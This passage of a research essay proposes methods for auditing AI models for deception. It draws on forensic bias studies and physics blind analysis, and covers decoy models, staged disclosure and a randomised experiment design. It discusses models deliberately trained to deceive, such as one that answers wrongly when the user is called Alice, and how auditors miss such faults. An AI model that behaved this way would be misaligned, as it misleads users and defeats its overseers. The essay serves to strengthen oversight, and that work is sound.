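There is a lot of evidence that context biases forensic experts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias. Trying hard to be fair does not protect experts from bias, and Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that experience doesn't either, and may make things worse by giving them stronger expectations.

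The evidence for the remedy is much weaker. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, most with no experience of such assessments, to judge a fictional sex offender's risk of reoffending. Participants filled in a standard risk scale using his age and criminal record, which put his risk below average. Other details, such as a lack of empathy for the victim, made him seem dangerous but were not part of the scale. One group never saw these details, another saw them from the start, and a third saw them only after completing the scale and learning its result. Everyone then said whether their own assessment would match the scale's.

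| When participants saw the extra details | People | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48% |
| From the start | 99 | 76% |
| After completing the scale | 103 | 72% |

Withholding the details made a clear difference, but delaying them made hardly any. Almost everyone who departed from the scale rated the man as more dangerous. The experiment doesn't show that they were wrong, because the man was fictional and there was no outcome to check. It also tested only the order of the information. Participants didn't record their confidence or face any limit on changes, both of which Dror, Thompson and colleagues consider important. But the third group knew the scale's answer before they read the details, and most of them still moved away from it. Giving an early verdict probably won't stop a judge from changing it later. Its main value is that other people can see what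 the judge thought before learning the rest.

Blinding may also matter less to specialists who have good evidence. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint experts and students varying amounts of information about the case and had them compare prints. Neither withholding the information nor removing only its irrelevant parts had a detectable effect. The experts were better than the students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing footwear marks, so their skill did not extend to a similar kind of comparison.

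### Hiding the answer from people who know everything else

Physicists use a method called blind analysis, which lets researchers keep their knowledge of an experiment. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other fields to adopt it. MacCoun explained in an interview with Stanford University (2015) that a computer adds noise or a hidden bias to the data, or scrambles the labels. The researchers choose their methods without knowing which hypothesis each choice favours, and see the true result when the analysis is essentially complete. They can analyse the data further after that, but have to report the extra work as "post-blind", which makes it less credible.

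Roodman describes an early case in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. The physicist Dunnington was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and the answer depended on an angle in his apparatus. He had his machinist pick an angle around 340 degrees, and didn't measure it accurately until he was ready to publish. He could use everything he knew about the apparatus to look for errors, but couldn't steer the result towards the value he expected.

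Researchers disagree about how much blinding helps. Roodman points to a set of particle lifetime measurements that agreed with one another suspiciously well. By chance, they would have agreed less closely 98.5% of the time, which suggests that some researchers stopped looking for errors once their answer looked right. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have found free quarks. After Luis Alvarez suggested that they analyse their data blind, they published nothing more on the subject. But Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, calls blinding overkill for a bias that may not exist in physics, and argues that it makes errors harder to find. Researchers on one experiment had to lift part of the blinding early to study their errors properly.

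Partial blinding would address part of Golub's second complaint. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes how researchers develop their methods openly on some early data and then leave those data out of the final result. Auditors could do the same by practising on a batch of transcripts that won't count towards their final result.

*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* reports an experiment in which 120 teams answered the same questions from the same data. Sixty-one teams wrote down their plans in advance, and 59 developed theirs on an altered version of the data. The second group departed from their plans less often, with strong evidence for the difference (a Bayes factor of 71). Both methods took about the same time. The experiment measured whether teams kept to their plans, which doesn't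 show whether the plans were good. MacCoun himself said that scientists should test blind analysis like any other treatment.

Auditors who read transcripts face a more basic obstacle. Golub quotes two advocates of blinding, Klein and Roodman, who concede that perhaps no blind technique works when people pick out signals by inspecting events one at a time. Auditors read transcripts this way, and nobody can add a hidden constant to a conversation. But an organiser can hide which model produced the conversation if there are other models to mix it with.

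### Decoys

A decoy is a model without the defect, which the judge audits in the same way as the suspect model. In cosmology, *HSC Year 1 cosmology results with the minimal bias method* (2021) ran its full analysis on three catalogues of galaxy shapes, two of them fake, without the analysts knowing which was real. A judge who audits three models without knowing which one the developer wants to release may still be lenient or harsh, but not toward that model in particular. The verdicts on the decoys also give the judge's false-alarm rate, which neither the 2025 auditing game nor *AuditBench* could measure.

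The Houston Forensic Science Center has been slipping mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work since 2015. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the laboratory gives examiners a gift card for spotting a mock case and fines them a dollar for mistaking a real case for a mock one. Three of 11 examiners recognised mock cases, one of them by smell, because the gun seemed too old for the case. When examiners knew they were being tested, they were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which many studies of firearms examiners count as correct.

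If that finding holds, judges in an open test have a reason to avoid committing themselves, and the test will understate the error rate of their everyday work. But the finding comes from one small laboratory, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation after critics raised concerns. The argument for using decoys to count false alarms doesn't depend on this finding. Requiring auditors to state a probability for every model would also still be sensible, since "inconclusive" verdicts can hide a lot of errors.

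### One audit in stages

These methods can be combined in a single audit, with a coordinator who holds the information and gives no verdict.

1. The coordinator removes the developer's name from the transcripts and mixes in transcripts from sound models.
2. The judge reads them and records a verdict on each, the probability that it is deceptive, and the passages that support the verdict. Nobody can alter this record later.
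3. The coordinator discloses the architecture and the facts about training. The judge then has time to search the data and run new tests.
4. The judge gives a second verdict and probability for each transcript.
5. The judge logs every change, the fact that prompted it, and any new evidence. If the judge has reversed a confident verdict, a second judge who hasn't seen the disclosed facts reviews the transcript.

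The order of disclosure in the third stage matters too. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of sequential unmasking that starts with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing information. In an audit, the judge would see a list of reward signals well before an engineer's theory of why the model behaves as it does. Scores from a probe or an automated monitor should probably also come late. In the experiments of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought a face looked more like the criminal's when they were told that software had rated the two as similar, although the ratings were random. The judge is not told at any stage what outcome the developer hopes for.

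A judge without the training facts may spend days on bad leads, as team 4 did in the auditing game. The blind stage should therefore be short, and most of the search should come after the judge learns those facts.

In an invented example, a judge gives verdicts on 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, then learns that the developer rewarded the model for high ratings from users. The judge changes 36 verdicts from honest to deceptive and none the other way. Of these changes, 20 are right and 16 are wrong. For 18 of the 36, the judge had asked the model the same question while posing as a user with the opposite view, and had received the opposite answer. Sixteen of those changes are right. For the other 18, the judge's only recorded reason was that such a model would be likely to flatter people, and four of those changes are right.

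| Verdicts counted | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 58 | 14 | 72% | 1.28 | +0.44 |
| After disclosure | 78 | 30 | 74% | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| After disclosure, keeping only changes with new evidence | 74 | 16 | 79% | 1.64 | +0.18 |

With the disclosure, the judge caught 20 more deceptions and its accuracy rose slightly, but d′ hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the judge had simply become more suspicious. If only 2% of transcripts were deceptive, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from about 8% to 5%.

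The third row shows that the disclosed fact was useful. It gave the judge an idea for a test, and the test improved sensitivity. But the fact also made the judge more willing to call transcripts deceptive without testing anything, and the resulting false alarms hid the improvement. Forensic scientists disagree in a similar way about context. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* recounts that some maintain context makes decisions more accurate, while a model by William Thompson shows that irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold and markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

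In a real audit, nobody knows which changes to a verdict are right, except on the decoys. The coordinator can still set a rule beforehand that a change counts only if the judge cites new evidence. A judge determined to change a verdict could find something to cite, but other people could then check it.

### The missing experiment

The staged audit compares a judge with the same judge a few days later, when the judge has also had more time and practice. To find out whether knowing how a system was built helps judges detect deception, researchers would need to randomise which judges get that knowledge.

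Researchers could train 20 variants of one base model. Ten would have a planted tendency to deceive, and the other ten would be honest decoys with harmless oddities, trained for just as long so that judges couldn't use the amount of training to tell them apart. Each judge would examine all 20, label each one deceptive or honest, and give a probability. Sam Bowman needed two hours for five models in the sabotage test, so 20 would take a working day at that pace.

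A randomly chosen half of the judges would read a briefing on the base model's architecture and on the data and rewards used to train the variants. The other half would read a neutral briefing of equal length, perhaps on the project's history and computing equipment. Both briefings should contain the same account of how models deceive and the same statement that half the variants are deceptive. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with the LLMimic tutorial, which taught persuasion tactics along with the facts about training.

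The second factor is whether the judge helped train the base model, which gives four groups.

| | Construction briefing | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Did not help train the model | Knowledge without ties | Neither |
| Helped train the model | Knowledge and ties | Ties, and whatever the judge learned on the job |

Builders must not know which variants are faulty, so a separate team would have to make the variants behind an information barrier. The instructions also need careful wording. In the 2025 game, Marks and colleagues did not tell the teams how their performance would be measured, because that would have revealed that there was one key discovery to make.

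If the briefing raises d′ among outsiders, knowing how the model was built helps them detect deception. If it only lowers c, a one-line warning might have had the same effect. Comparing builders with outsiders who have also read the briefing comes closest to isolating the effect of having built the model. A higher c among the builders would suggest leniency. The analysts could also work blind, with scrambled group labels, until they had settled their methods.

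The sample can be modest if the effect is large. Suppose that judges with the neutral briefing are right 60% of the time and those with the construction briefing 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements in each arm is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. This gives about 356. But 20 judgements by one person aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. If the correlation between a judge's own judgements is ρ and each judge makes m of them, the required number grows by a factor of

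1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 694 judgements, or 35 judges.

For a judge with no bias toward either answer, 60% and 70% accuracy correspond to a d′ of about 0.51 and 1.05, and the same sample has roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference too. It could also detect a shift in c of about 0.27, half the shift in the worked example. The assumed correlation, ρ, is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. If ρ were 0.2, each arm would need 86 judges.

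With 35 judges in each of the four groups, the experiment would need 140 people. That is enough to detect a ten-point difference between any two groups, but not to establish that the briefing helps outsiders more than builders. Detecting a ten-point difference between the briefing's effects on outsiders and on builders would take about 70 judges per group, or 280 in all. Even comparing just two groups would take about 143 judges in each if the briefing's true benefit were five points. A null result from the 140-person study would therefore rule out only a large benefit.

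All these numbers are for a fixed set of 20 variants. A result that depended on two or three unusual variants might not hold for others, so the researchers should plant several kinds of deception and repeat the study with a second base model.

### Leaks, planted faults and scarce builders

Experts may recognise a model even after the organisers remove its name. An editor who can tell machine prose from human prose might well learn to tell one company's models from another's. Rewriting the transcripts would remove some of the cues to the model's identity, but it might also remove signs of deception.

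Organisers can also break the blinding by mistake. In the 2025 game, they failed to remove labels for hidden notes from 44 of about 70,000 training conversations, and one team found the labels and used them to draw out more strange behaviour. Researchers can measure how far the blinding failed by asking judges, after they give their verdicts, to guess the developer and say which models they think are decoys, perhaps with a gift card for a correct answer. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably held. If some judges guess well, the researchers can report how their verdicts differed from the others', though these judges may also be more skilled. In the proposed experiment, builders will know their own base model, which does no harm as long as they can't tell the faulty variants from the sound ones.

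A more serious objection is that planted deception may not resemble real deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It misleads Alice, but probably only as a trained response, and a judge who is good at detecting such responses may be poor at detecting a model that plans. Smith and colleagues think that deliberately trained models are promising for research, but that their beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish as those of ordinary models.

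The experiment could avoid part of this problem by asking judges about something the organisers can check, such as whether a model reported a task result that contradicted its own records. The organisers would then know whether the statement was false, but not why the model made it. It would also help to plant the same fault using several training methods and to include well-documented faults that arose by accident. If the briefing helped with every kind of fault, it would be more reasonable to expect it to help with strategic deception, but that would still be an extrapolation.

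Finally, there may not be enough builders. Few people know how a frontier model was built, most of them presumably know only their own part, and their employers may not want to spare them for a day to judge it. Having each judge examine more variants would help only a little. If every judge examined 100 variants instead of 20, each arm would still need 22 judges, and with a correlation of 0.05, no number of variants would reduce that below 18.

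A university could avoid the shortage by recruiting people with some training in machine learning and having a random half of them spend a few weeks helping to train a small model. This would also randomise the comparison between builders and outsiders, which no study of company staff could do. But a few weeks on a student project don't create the loyalty, shares or career that tie an engineer to a company. If these builders were as strict as outsiders, that would be weak evidence of how a developer's own staff judge a model the company is about to sell.

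Researchers could cheaply test whether a briefing contains anything useful by putting one briefing or the other in AI judges' instructions and running the comparison thousands of times. However, copies of one model share the same tendencies, so researchers would get a precise answer about that model but might learn very little about human judges.
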